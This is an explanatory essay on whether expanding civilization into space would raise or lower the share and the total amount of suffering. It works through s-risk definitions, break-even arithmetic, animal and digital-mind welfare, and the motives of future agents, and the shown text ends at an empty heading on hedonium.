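# Would the Expansion of Civilization Raise or Lower the Share of Suffering?

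## Suffering as a share and as a total

If people, or machines that people build, settle other planets and star systems, the number of beings able to feel pleasure and pain could grow enormously. Writers on the long-term future disagree about whether suffering would then shrink to a very small share of all experience or take up a larger share than it does now. Even if the share fell, the total amount of suffering could rise because there would be so much more experience overall. Most of this debate has taken place since about 2011 among philosophers and researchers close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Much of it is in essays and comment threads rather than journals.

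### Expansion, and who expects what

*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) uses "colonizing space" to mean creating self-sustaining colonies, eventually including some outside the Solar System. A town of a few thousand people on Mars would count, but it would barely change the total amount of suffering. The dispute is about expansion in a stronger sense, in which civilization from Earth settles space and the number of minds rises by a very large factor.

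The size of the future population depends on how far civilization spreads. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry compares a future in which humanity stays on Earth with futures bounded by the Solar System, the Milky Way or the known limits of physics. He estimates how long each would last and how many lives it would hold per century. As a rough illustration, ten billion people around each of a hundred billion stars, a low estimate of the number in the Milky Way, would come to 10^21 people, more than a hundred billion times the number alive now.

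Biology need not limit the number of minds, either. Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and living things use only a little of that. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argues that a civilization that harvested more of its stars' energy could run orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does today. If some of that computation were sentient, the number of minds would depend on the supply of energy rather than habitable land.

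Nobody has settled whether a digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience, is possible. Max Daniel noted in a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for one in principle. If those views are wrong, far fewer beings could suffer, but the question of how expansion would affect suffering remains. Baumann points out in *S-risk FAQ* (2017) that people could carry wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets without any artificial sentience.

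Among the optimists, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects altruistic values to have more influence on the future than they have now (*Why might the future be good?*, 2013). West argues that people mostly cause suffering out of laziness, and that technology will tend to make the lazy option the kinder one (*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, 2017). Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their case on what future agents would probably want (*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*).

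Tomasik is the most persistent doubter. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue that people overestimate how good the future will be, partly because they avoid thinking about unpleasant alternatives. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jim Buhler have since criticized particular steps in the optimists' reasoning.

The two camps contradict each other less than this line-up suggests. Althaus and Gloor think the future holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, plausibly quite a bit more, but they reject extreme confidence about the margin. Tomasik thinks colonization is more likely than not to cause more suffering than it prevents, and he says explicitly that he is counting only total suffering, not happiness. Someone could accept both his claim and most of West's. The real disagreements are easier to see when we specify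 exactly which quantity each person is forecasting.

### What makes something an s-risk

The doubters' central term is *s-risk*, short for suffering risk. Daniel's talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk defines it as the risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Baumann gives a similar definition and also quotes a second, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. Althaus and Gloor's essay, last edited in 2019, uses the second definition.

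An increase in suffering can be large compared with Earth's past suffering but small compared with the suffering expected in the future. If someone already expects the future to contain 10^30 units of suffering, an event that added 10^20 units would raise that total by only one part in ten billion, even though it might far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. For a question about forecasts, Earth's past suffering is the better yardstick because it doesn't change when the forecast does.

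Neither definition mentions happiness, so an event can be an s-risk even in a future that is mostly happy. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy individuals. They classify it as an s-risk but not an existential risk (roughly, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential), since nearly all of the good future survives. About one in ten billion beings would be unhappy. At that proportion, most likely none of the roughly eight billion people alive today would be unhappy. Yet 10^25 is more than a quadrillion times the present human population.

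Daniel makes a related point with a much grimmer example, a universe in which one quarter is full of suffering and three quarters are full of happiness. Since this is also an s-risk, the term covers futures in which suffering is one part in four and futures in which it is one part in ten billion. Knowing that someone considers s-risks likely therefore tells us almost nothing about the share of suffering they expect. Magnus Vinding, a critic of the view that happy lives can make up for miserable ones, raises a similar case in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*. He asks about a minority living in extreme and unrelenting suffering that is relatively small but vast in absolute terms.

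### The break-even rule

The *suffering share* of a future is its suffering divided by all its valenced experience, where valenced experience is whatever feels good or bad, weighted by how long it lasts and how intense it is. *Total suffering* is the absolute amount. If the size of a future is all the valenced experience in it, then

total suffering = size × suffering share.

When size grows *k*-fold, total suffering falls only if the share falls by more than a factor of *k*. If the share is 20% before expansion (an invented figure) and *k* is one million, the share has to drop below 0.00002% for the total to fall. A million is a modest value for *k*, because ten billion people around every star in one galaxy would exceed it a hundred thousand times over.

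Many writers give the ratio of happiness to suffering instead of the share of suffering. A ratio of *r* to 1 is a suffering share of 1/(1+*r*), so 4 to 1 is 20% and 99 to 1 is 1%. The table applies this conversion to a million-fold expansion that starts from a 20% share.

| Happiness per unit of suffering after expansion | Suffering share | Total suffering compared with no expansion |
|---|---|---|
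| 1 | 50% | 2.5 million times as much |
| 4 | 20% | 1 million times as much |
| 99 | 1% | 50,000 times as much |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 500 times as much |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% | 5 times as much |
| 4,999,999 | 0.00002% | the same |

The fifth row is close to a real forecast. Althaus and Gloor report that notable effective altruists, in private communication, put the ratio of future happiness to suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor consider this far too high. But even if these optimists are right about the share, total suffering still rises fivefold on these numbers.

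There is a reason the bar sits so high. New minds elsewhere cannot cancel suffering that already exists. If Earth keeps its original 0.2 units of suffering and everyone added by expansion is perfectly happy forever, the total stays at 0.2 and the share lands exactly on the break-even value of 0.00002%. For the total to fall, expansion has to remove suffering that would otherwise have occurred, and also add less than it removes. Tomasik arrives at much the same place from the side of computation. He writes that unless the "suffering density" of all the new computation were exceedingly low, multiplying the computation would probably multiply the suffering. (Density here is suffering per unit of computing, so it also depends on how much of the computing feels anything. A civilization whose machines were almost all unconscious could have a low density and a high share at the same time.)

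If total suffering falls as civilization expands, the share must also fall, and by an enormous factor, but if the total rises, the share could rise or fall. Even good evidence that the share will fall therefore seldom addresses Tomasik's worry, which is about the total, and his worry is not by itself a reason to expect the share to rise.

An exchange from July 2017 shows how easily people confuse these quantities. West had concluded that the future would contain less suffering. The next morning a commenter objected that the future may hold much larger populations, for instance because of space colonization, so the absolute amount of suffering could rise or fall even if the argument works and the fraction falls. Baumann's FAQ makes the same objection in nearly the same words. West replied "Good point!" and said he had reworded the step to make clear that he meant less *net* suffering.

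Net suffering is a third quantity, defined as suffering minus happiness, and it can fall while total suffering rises. Suppose a future of size 1 has a 20% share of suffering, which gives 0.2 units of suffering and 0.8 of happiness. If that future grows a million-fold and the share halves to 10%, it has 100,000 units of suffering and 900,000 of happiness. Net suffering has fallen from −0.6 to −800,000, but there is 500,000 times as much suffering. West's revised claim and the commenter's worry are both true of this future. The rewording made West's step more precise but didn't answer the commenter's question.

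### What an "expected share" could mean

The discussion so far treats the future as known. If several futures are possible, phrases like "the share we should expect" have more than one meaning. The invented example below uses numbers chosen to make this ambiguity as plain as possible.

| Future | Probability | Size | Suffering share | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | certain, if nobody expands | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
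| Expansion goes well | 90%, given expansion | 10^6 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Expansion goes badly | 10%, given expansion | 10^7 | 40% | 4,000,000 |

Whether expansion raises or lowers the share of suffering depends on how the share is calculated. The most likely share with expansion is 0.01%, two thousand times lower than the 20% without it. The *average share*, which is the mean of the possible shares weighted only by probability, is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4%, still a fifth of the share without expansion. The *size-weighted share* is expected suffering divided by expected total experience. Expected suffering is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 4,000,000 = 400,090 and expected experience is 0.9 × 10^6 + 0.1 × 10^7 = 1,900,000, so the size-weighted share is about 21%, slightly worse than without expansion.

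Meanwhile, expected total suffering has risen about two million-fold, from 0.2 to 400,090. Even if things go well, total suffering is 500 times higher, because the share fell by a factor of two thousand while the size rose by a factor of a million.

Which of these figures to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what the future will probably be like should look at the most likely share or the whole spread. But estimating how much of the expected experience will be suffering requires the size-weighted share, since larger futures contain more experience. Anyone adding up welfare across possible futures also needs the size-weighted share. The measures differ most when a future's size is correlated with its quality. If every possible future had the same size, the average share and the size-weighted share would be equal.

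The correlation can also favor the optimists. Althaus and Gloor concede that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, but they note that the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios containing vast amounts of it. In a second invented example, there is a 90% chance of a future of size 10^6 in which suffering makes up 60% of experience, and a 10% chance of a future of size 10^9 in which it makes up 1%. Suffering will most likely predominate, and its average share is about 54%. But its size-weighted share is only about 1.5%, or about 65 units of expected happiness for each unit of expected suffering. Someone could sincerely report that ratio and still believe that the future will probably be miserable.

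Tomasik and West ran into this problem under West's post. Tomasik argued that the future would probably be alien to human values and that the resulting balance of welfare was unclear. West answered that any positive probability of a future shaped by human values should make the expected value positive. Two years later, Tomasik clarified in the same thread that he had meant the probability that the future is positive, whereas West probably meant the expected value, which includes scenarios where human-like values persist (Tomasik thought these unlikely). They therefore disagreed about the world somewhat less than they had thought.

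Ratios of happiness to suffering do not average the way shares do. In the first example, the good outcome has 9,999 units of happiness per unit of suffering and the bad one has 1.5. The probability-weighted mean of those ratios is about 9,000 to 1, which the formula 1/(1+*r*) converts to a share of roughly 0.01%, about what the good outcome alone would give. Dividing expected happiness by expected suffering gives about 3.7 to 1, which converts correctly to the size-weighted share of 21%. The formula therefore works for a single future or a ratio of two expectations, but not for an expectation of ratios. If someone estimates "a thousand to one" without saying how they combined their scenarios, readers may be unable to recover the share that person believes in.

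Verbal forecasts are compatible with an even wider range of shares. Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one locked-up child. Tomasik, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, writes that the expected ratio of suffering to happiness in a post-human future is far higher than in Omelas. If we suppose Omelas has ten thousand citizens, that means far higher than one in ten thousand by headcount, which fits shares of 1% and 60% equally well. He adds that there is a nontrivial chance of more suffering than happiness, but this too describes only one tail of the distribution and doesn't specify its middle.

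### Heads, hours and intensity

The share of suffering also depends on what one counts. In Althaus and Gloor's case of 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones, about one being in ten billion is unhappy. Suppose each unhappy being feels its condition a thousand times as strongly as each happy being feels its own. Weighted by intensity, the share rises to one in ten million. If the unhappy also live only a hundredth as long, weighting by lifespan as well lowers the share to one in a billion. The population is the same under all three measures, but the largest share is a thousand times the smallest.

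With digital minds, even duration is ambiguous. Daniel opens his talk with a scene from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator wants to break the will of Greta, an uploaded human mind who refuses to work as a virtual butler. He speeds up her time so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. If he waits five seconds and she experiences six months, clock time understates her suffering by a factor of about three million. Subjective time seems the obvious measure, but a forecaster has to choose it, and anyone who forecasts in "minds per century" or "people alive at any one time" has implicitly chosen a different measure.

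Comparisons across species are harder still. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say there is no clear answer to how much the experience of a human, a cow and a beetle should each count in a sum. They discuss weighting animals by how conscious they are, or how likely they are to be conscious, using brain mass, neuron count and mental abilities as proxies. If small animals or simple digital processes vastly outnumber everyone else, the choice of weights may affect the share of suffering more than any fact about how the larger minds live.

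Once intensity counts, the share of suffering depends on how pain is weighed against pleasure, and there is no agreed unit for comparing an hour of agony with an hour of bliss. Althaus and Gloor say that estimates of the ratio seem meaningless without a specified exchange rate between happiness and suffering. For their own discussion, they treat extreme happiness and extreme suffering as roughly equally good and bad. Two people could agree on every experience that will ever occur and still report different shares if they used different exchange rates, so a forecast of the share can't be purely factual. The best available remedy is to state the exchange rate, as Althaus and Gloor do. Total suffering avoids this problem because calculating it doesn't involve weighing pain against pleasure, though it still requires comparing one pain with another.

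Finally, a universe with no valenced experience has a total of zero, but its share of suffering is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. If the alternative to expansion is an empty universe, we can therefore say that expansion would raise the total, but not whether it would lower the share. An average share has to leave out empty futures. If an empty universe and a future with a 10% share each have a 50% probability, the average share is 10%, not 5%. The size-weighted share is also 10%, but it needs no special rule to exclude empty futures, because they add nothing to the numerator or the denominator. Nearly empty futures cause a milder problem. Tomasik observed in a comment on West's post that if efficient technology eliminates suffering by eliminating consciousness, it eliminates happiness too. The little experience that remained could then have almost any share of suffering,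 though the total would be small.

### Separating the forecast from the valuation

People who agree about the share often disagree about whether expansion would be good, which is easy to mistake for a disagreement about the facts. Althaus has suggested separating two numbers. The *E-ratio* is a person's forecast of how much good the future will contain for each unit of bad. The *N-ratio* is the same person's moral judgment of how much good is needed to outweigh one unit of bad. The future looks worth having to that person when E is greater than N. Althaus and Gloor similarly write that efforts to prevent extinction are positive by someone's values only if that person's expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds their normative exchange rate.

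Suppose two people both have an E-ratio of 1,000, but one has an N-ratio of 10 and the other has an N-ratio of 10,000. They expect the same future, but the first welcomes it and the second would rather it did not happen. Evidence about digital minds or human motives would bring them to agree only if it moved their E-ratio below 10 or above 10,000. Two other people might share an N-ratio of 1 but disagree about what will happen, with one having an E-ratio of 1,000 and the other an E-ratio of 0.5. If happiness and suffering are the only goods and bads they recognize, the first expects suffering's share to be about 0.1% and the second expects it to be about 67%.

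Baumann uses the same scheme but inverts the expected ratio, putting suffering over happiness, so a low figure means optimism. He multiplies this ratio by the normative ratio, and a high product favors work on s-risks over work on preventing extinction. His product equals N divided by E, so the two versions agree. But a reader who doesn't check which ratio each version uses could easily mistake an optimist for a pessimist.

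An E-ratio translates into a suffering share only under fairly strict conditions. It is a ratio of expected amounts, so it corresponds to a share weighted by the size of each possible future, not to the average or most likely share. "Good" and "bad" also cover more than happiness and suffering. Someone who values knowledge, art and friendship for their own sake might give a high E-ratio to a civilization rich in them even if half of all felt experience there is painful, while someone who considers injustice bad in itself might give a low one to a future that is pleasant for everybody but unfair.

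Neither ratio accounts for the size of the future, which is what matters on some moral views. A future a million times larger is a million times better if E is greater than N, and a million times worse if E is less than N. For someone who thinks no amount of good can outweigh severe suffering, N is infinite and E is irrelevant. Such a person has little use for a forecast of the share of suffering and wants to know the total. Although they argue for the opposite conclusion, Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that on very suffering-focused views, colonizing space may not seem desirable even if the future has a much better ratio of value to disvalue than the present, because colonization would multiply the number of sentient beings and therefore the absolute amount of disvalue. They think other considerations, chiefly what might happen in the universe without humans, move such views closer to their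 own conclusion.

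## Projecting from the people and animals alive today

The simplest way to forecast the share of suffering is to assume that civilization spreads without changing much, estimate how well the lives of today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals go, and scale up the results. Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin their essay with this first approximation, then turn to the motives of future agents.

Multiplying every population by the same factor raises total suffering but leaves the share unchanged. The share changes only if the mix of beings changes or their lives go differently.

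### How many animals there are for each human

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put farmed land animals at three to four times the human population and farmed fish at about thirteen times. The estimates they use for wild animals imply that for every human there are ten thousand vertebrates and between a hundred million and ten billion insects and spiders.

Newer counts of farmed animals are similar. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on United Nations data, people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, nearly eleven for every person alive. But if we weight experience by how long it lasts, the number alive at any moment matters more than the number killed in a year, because most factory-farmed chickens live less than two months. The Sentience Institute, a research organization, estimates that farms hold about 31 billion land animals and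 between 39 and 216 billion fish at any given time, or roughly four land animals and five to 26 fish per person.

These ratios leave out crustaceans. Fishcount, a project that estimates how many aquatic animals are killed for food, estimates that 630 billion farmed crustaceans were killed in 2022, with a range of 310 to 950 billion, compared with 133 billion farmed fish. If crustaceans can suffer, a projection without them leaves out the suffering of the largest group of farmed animals by number killed.

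Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the number of animals per human to fall. They think it more likely than not that animal farming will shrink or end, and wild populations have been declining for a long time. They expect the ratio to be lower than today's even if settlers take wildlife to other planets. If human lives contain proportionally less suffering than animal lives, this shift would lower the overall share of suffering even if no individual's life improved.

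### How well the lives go

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that average human welfare is probably positive. Far more people remember feeling enjoyment or love than pain or depression, and when researchers sampled Americans' moods, happiness averaged 65 out of 100. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. They treat the suicide figure cautiously, since someone with a miserable life may go on living for their children's sake or out of fear of hell. But people with depression have a suicide rate 10 to 25 times that of the general population, so the rate does seem to rise as life gets worse.

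*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a World Happiness Report chapter based on Gallup's worldwide polling, found that positive emotions are about twice as frequent as negative ones. Read naively, that is a suffering share of about 33%, but the conversion is very loose. Gallup asks people whether they felt certain things during much of the previous day. The comparison sets laughter, enjoyment and interest against worry, sadness and anger, so it leaves out physical pain, and it ignores intensity.

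The intensity of suffering could change the answer. Suppose one hour in ten thousand is agony, and agony is ten thousand times as intense as an ordinary pleasant hour. Weighted by intensity, suffering then makes up about half of all experience, even if nearly everyone reports being happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this possibility but still think current human welfare is positive on most consequentialist views.

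They judge the average life on a factory farm to be negative. Farmed animals usually have enough food and water, and generations of breeding have lowered their stress levels. But they also suffer extreme confinement, painful deaths and harmful breeding. Chickens bred for meat, for example, may spend their last two weeks in pain because their joints can't support their weight. Experts disagree about particular species. The book *Compassion, by the Pound* rates the lives of caged hens and pigs as negative but those of beef cattle, dairy cows and meat chickens as positive.

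The disagreement about meat chickens matters because, on the Sentience Institute's estimates, they make up more than half of farmed land animals. Fish are about 78% of all farmed animals, and cows and pigs about 1% each, yet the welfare evidence that Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite is mostly about birds and mammals. Even the extent of factory farming is uncertain. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 74% of farmed land animals are factory-farmed, or 94% of farmed animals when fish are included, but cautions that the global estimate relies partly on figures without a clearly documented method.

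They are even less sure about wild animals, whose average welfare they call very unclear but potentially negative. Most small animals belong to species that produce enormous numbers of young, nearly all of which soon die, often painfully. It is unclear whether a newly hatched insect feels much, or anything. Human observers also tend to imagine themselves in the animal's place, but a person would suffer in cold that doesn't bother a polar bear.

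### Why the weighting decides the answer

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put these judgments into a mathematical model. Spreading today's kind of civilization through space has positive expected value when they weight each being by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominate the sum. The expected value becomes negative if they use the square root of that number instead, because suffering wild animals then dominate.

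To see how this happens, suppose a human has 100 billion neurons and an insect has 100,000, both round figures. The human's experience counts a million times as much as the insect's if we weight by neuron count, and a thousand times as much if we weight by the square root of neuron count. Suppose also, for illustration, that 20% of human experience and 60% of insect experience is suffering, and that each being's experience totals five units times its weight. The table gives the result per human.

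| Insects per human | Weighting | Combined weight of the insects (one human = 1) | Happiness minus suffering | Suffering share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Neuron count | 0.1 | +2.9 | 24% |
| 100,000 | Square root | 100 | −97 | 60% |
| 100 million | Neuron count | 100 | −97 | 60% |
| 100 million | Square root | 100,000 | about −100,000 | 60% |

The first two rows describe the same world, with the same welfare for every human and insect. The sign flips because the insects' combined weight rises from a tenth of a human's to that of a hundred humans.

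The last two rows use the low end of the estimate for today's insect population, and at that ratio insects dominate the result under either weighting. With these numbers, weighting by neuron count gives a positive result only if there are fewer than three million insects per human, at most a thirtieth of today's ratio. Otherwise, insect lives would have to be better than the example assumes, or people would have to improve them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have low confidence in their assumptions about the future ratio of insects to humans, the welfare of each, and the chance that humanity will improve wild lives. They say that changing such assumptions could flip the sign again.

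The sign of net welfare in the model also doesn't show whether the share of suffering will rise or fall. If we trade happiness and suffering one for one, positive net welfare only means that the share is below 50%. To see the effect of expansion, we have to compare today's population mix with the future one. Suppose the number of insects per human falls from 100 million to 100,000. Under neuron-count weighting, the share of suffering drops from 60% to 24%. Under square-root weighting, it barely changes because even the smaller insect population far outweighs the humans.

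Total suffering could rise even if suffering per human fell. In the favorable case, suffering per human falls from 301 units to 1.3, but a million-fold increase in the number of humans would still multiply total suffering by about 4,300.

### Two historical trends

Another way to project is to extend past trends instead of today's levels. Most of the trends for humans look encouraging. Helliwell and colleagues compared how people rated their lives in 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, and found significant gains in 79 of 136 countries and significant losses in 41. Ratings fell in most Western industrial countries but rose a great deal in many Central and Eastern European ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point to declining violence and growing cooperation.

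Whether people feel better is less clear. Helliwell and colleagues report that negative emotions have become more common in every region of the world, so people can rate their lives more highly while feeling bad more often. Anthis (2022) notes in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* that a long-running American survey shows little change in happiness since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic.

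The number of farmed animals has mostly risen. Faunalytics found that slaughter of land animals grew by 1.85% in 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population, with chickens and ducks driving the long-run increase. Fish farming has grown faster. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the number of farmed fish killed each year rose nine-fold between 1990 and 2019, to 124 billion, while the human population grew by less than 50%. Production by weight rose only about six-fold, from 9 to 56 million tonnes, so a tonne of farmed fish contained more animals in 2019 than in 1990.

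Anthis lists historical progress as an argument for optimism and historical harms as an argument for pessimism. He objects that the progress has mostly benefited a narrow range of the beings who might exist in the future, so it is weak evidence about minds outside that range. DiGiovanni makes the point by imagining a forecaster in 1921 who expects moral progress to prevent any large new source of human-caused suffering. Factory farming would have proved that forecaster badly wrong.

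If we count only humans and farmed animals, the share of suffering may well have risen over the past century, assuming that factory-farmed lives are as bad as Brauner and Grosse-Holz think. Counting wild animals could reverse that, because humans have displaced a lot of wildlife. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* notes that wild mammals now weigh less in total than they did before humans, although mammals as a whole weigh more. If most wild lives are bad, losing wild animals lowered the share. So whether the share has risen or fallen depends on how much weight we give to small wild animals such as beetles.

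### Wildlife on other planets

Expansion could also take wild animals into space. Settlers might terraform planets, altering the atmosphere and climate until plants and animals could live there. A more speculative proposal, directed panspermia, would scatter microbes across the galaxy in the hope that some would survive. Tomasik (2014) describes the "panbiotic ethics" of Michael Mautner, who wants to maximize the mass of living matter multiplied by the time it lasts, measured in kilogram-years. Mautner adds that quality of life matters too, but someone who pursued his main target could fill many planets with animals whose lives were mostly bad.

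DiGiovanni shows that even a tiny probability can make this important. He supposes a one-in-a-million (0.0001%) chance that our descendants will spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths. Human survival would then add, in expectation, as much wildlife as Earth has now. Even if people eliminated all wild animal suffering on Earth, they would only offset this expected addition, assuming that the new wildlife lasted as long and suffered as much as Earth's.

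That is a strong argument about total suffering, but it has little bearing on the share. A scenario with one chance in a million can change the average share by at most 0.0001 percentage points, however horrible it is. The size-weighted share depends on what else the future contains. Suppose we expect a million Earths' worth of experience, 1% of it suffering. Adding one expected Earth of wildlife, with a suffering share of 60%, raises the size-weighted share from 1% to about 1.00006%. Wildlife could change this share substantially only if it made up a large part of all expected experience, which would require either a much higher probability or a future with few other minds.

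Tomasik considers the spread of wildlife a serious risk but gives reasons to doubt that terraforming will matter much. He cites estimates that terraforming would take at least thousands of years. He expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred, and digital minds don't need breathable air. Panspermia troubles him more in the long run because small capsules of microbes are relatively easy to send. But he thinks a civilization advanced enough to send them would probably also send self-replicating spacecraft, so most spacefaring life would be digital.

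His argument allows for simulated wildlife. People who loved nature might build virtual forests, and biologists might simulate evolution repeatedly to study how it turns out. If the simulated animals had sufficiently lifelike digital brains, they could suffer as real ones do. The number of habitable planets would then not limit wild-animal suffering, though the simulated animals would still be only part of what the computers were running.

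### Crisp's case for pessimism

In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp imagines an asteroid that would destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. He argues that it is at least as reasonable to think the collision would be good overall as to think it would be bad or to suspend judgment. He doesn't claim that this pessimistic view is correct.

Crisp bases his argument on the example of an hour of torture by electric shock, and doesn't estimate whether suffering currently exceeds happiness. He suggests that it is as reasonable to think no amount of pleasure could counterbalance that hour as to think some amount could. If no amount could, then a future that contains one such hour is bad on balance, however happy everyone else is.

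Crisp expects billions of hours of extreme agony if life continues, but his argument would hold even if there were only one hour. In Althaus's terms, he is defending an infinite N-ratio for the worst suffering. Someone could accept his whole argument and still forecast that only one part in a billion of future experience will be suffering.

Crisp's paper raises a problem for measuring the present balance. Few people who judge how bad torture is have undergone it, and those who have may be unable to recall how it felt. Crisp quotes Harriet Martineau, who wrote in 1844 that she could remember having had excruciating pain from a tumor but couldn't bring back the sensation. If that is typical, people who rate their lives in a survey may give too little weight to their worst hours, which would make the share of suffering in human lives higher than the surveys suggest. Memories of intense pleasure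 may fade in the same way, though, so the net bias is hard to guess.

### Evolved minds and designed minds

Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave digital minds out of their projection. They concede that this may be too simple, because a civilization capable of interstellar travel will probably be extremely different from ours. They also give reasons, credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, why evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Animals try to cut pain short and prolong pleasure, so pain has to be more intense for them to learn as much in less time. A single injury can also destroy an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them as much. Boredom and satiation limit pleasure too, because an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else.

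None of this has to be true of a designed mind. An engineer could build a system that learns from mild warnings, or one whose enjoyment never fades. A careless engineer might build one that suffers more than any animal. We can't learn much about which of these is likely from hens and beetles, because their capacity for pain came from natural selection and, in the hens' case, from breeding for meat and eggs.

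The proportions could change just as radically. If designed minds had a thousand times as much experience as all evolved creatures combined, changing every evolved life from pure misery to pure bliss would lower the overall share of suffering by only about 0.1 percentage points.

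## What future agents would want to create

If designed minds come to have nearly all experience, the share of suffering will depend mostly on who builds them and why. The main argument that this share will fall toward zero is that many agents want happiness for its own sake, few want suffering for its own sake, and agents with enough power get what they want. A growing fraction of experience should then be happiness that agents created on purpose.

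The philosopher William MacAskill states this asymmetry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People generally use resources to get what they want, for themselves or others, so good outcomes are easy to explain. Bad outcomes tend to be side effects of pursuing something else. Malevolent people exist but are rare.

Factory farming fits this description. Almost nobody wants a hen to suffer, yet billions of hens live badly because people want cheap meat and eggs. The asymmetry therefore leads to a low share of suffering only if the happiness agents deliberately create is large compared with the suffering they cause as a side effect, and optimists have to argue for that separately.

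### Altruists with 1% of the resources

Christiano compares two stories about why the future might be good. In one, people pursue their own interests, bargain, and end up with a pleasant world. In the other, altruists use their influence to make the world good on purpose. He thinks altruists would produce most of the value even with 1% of the resources.

His reason is that self-interest gives people little cause to create as many new people as they could, or to ensure that they are happy. A selfish civilization might spend nearly all its resources on automation that feels nothing, or fill the world with minds that crave survival but feel no joy. He doubts that any law of nature makes productive minds happy. Altruists would aim directly to create many minds and make them happy.

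For 1% of resources to produce more value than the other 99%, each unit of altruistic spending must produce over 99 times as much value as the average unit of other spending. That is plausible if most other spending creates no minds, or creates minds whose pleasures and pains roughly cancel. But Christiano offers no estimate, and calls his answer to this part of the question "mostly vague hand-waving."

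He expects altruists to have far more than 1%, partly because he thinks selection favors patient agents. He also expects people's values to be fairly compatible. By his own standards, a successful bargain among humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps ten times worse than getting exactly what he wants, but probably not a thousand times worse. When a commenter asked what would keep those values intact, he conceded that they could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He put the probability that people would handle it above 50% but below 90%.

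### Preferences that agree, differ or oppose

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a more detailed version, comparing what future agents will want for others with what people today would want after ideal reflection. The two sets of preferences are parallel if they agree, and anti-parallel if future agents see value exactly where we see disvalue. They are orthogonal if future agents care about things we regard as neutral, such as covering planets with geometric sculptures.

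If future agents care about moral reflection, they will be better at it than we are. They will probably be more intelligent and have more time, and they may be able to sample other beings' experiences directly. Their preferences are therefore more likely to agree with ours than to oppose them. If instead their values drift, or humanity loses control to an AI with unintended goals, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect their preferences to be unrelated to ours. The space of possible preferences is so large that it would be a strange coincidence if theirs were the exact opposite of ours.

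Present-day humans aren't a random draw from that space, and some are sadistic or vengeful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that the large majority of what people want for others is positive. In one calculation, they assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones. DiGiovanni considers this too optimistic and would go no higher than 10 to 1. He thinks the agents who proliferate will tend to favor the spread of life, and that even well-meant projects could increase extreme suffering as a result.

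If all of this spending went into creating happy or miserable minds, at the same cost per unit of experience, a 40-to-1 ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic spending would give a suffering share of about 2.4%, and a 10-to-1 ratio would give about 9%. Both shares are low, but far above the one-in-a-million share that some effective altruists expect. For motives alone to produce that share, altruistic spending would have to be a million times anti-altruistic spending.

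Brauner and Grosse-Holz next divide future beings into powerful agents and powerless beings. They expect powerful agents to use their tools to make their own lives go well. They also expect these agents to cooperate, because a civilization that survived long enough to settle space would probably be well coordinated. Powerful agents should therefore be mostly happy, but they may be a small minority. They could create far more powerless beings as tools, including farm animals, robots, and simulated minds for science or entertainment.

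If the powerful don't care how their tools feel, the tools' welfare will depend on whatever their design produces. Nobody knows what that welfare would be for digital minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think even a little concern would probably lead designers to make it positive, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

The share of suffering depends on whether agents build minds in order to make them happy. A mind designed for work uses its resources to work, and feels pleasure or pain only incidentally. A mind designed for bliss can use all its resources for bliss, so it should produce far more happiness from the same amount. Devoting a modest amount of resources to such minds could therefore outweigh the incidental pleasure and pain of a huge number of minds designed for work. Minds designed for agony would produce suffering just as efficiently, and someone might build them out of sadism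 or for strategic reasons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect many more resources to go into bliss.

They conclude that a settled universe has positive expected value on a majority of welfarist views (views on which what matters is how well lives go), though not an overwhelming majority. The weakest part of their argument is the assumption that anyone will build minds for bliss on a large scale. They extrapolate from the fact that people help strangers and have children they hope will be happy, but nobody has yet built minds just to fill them with happiness.

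### Hedonium and dolorium

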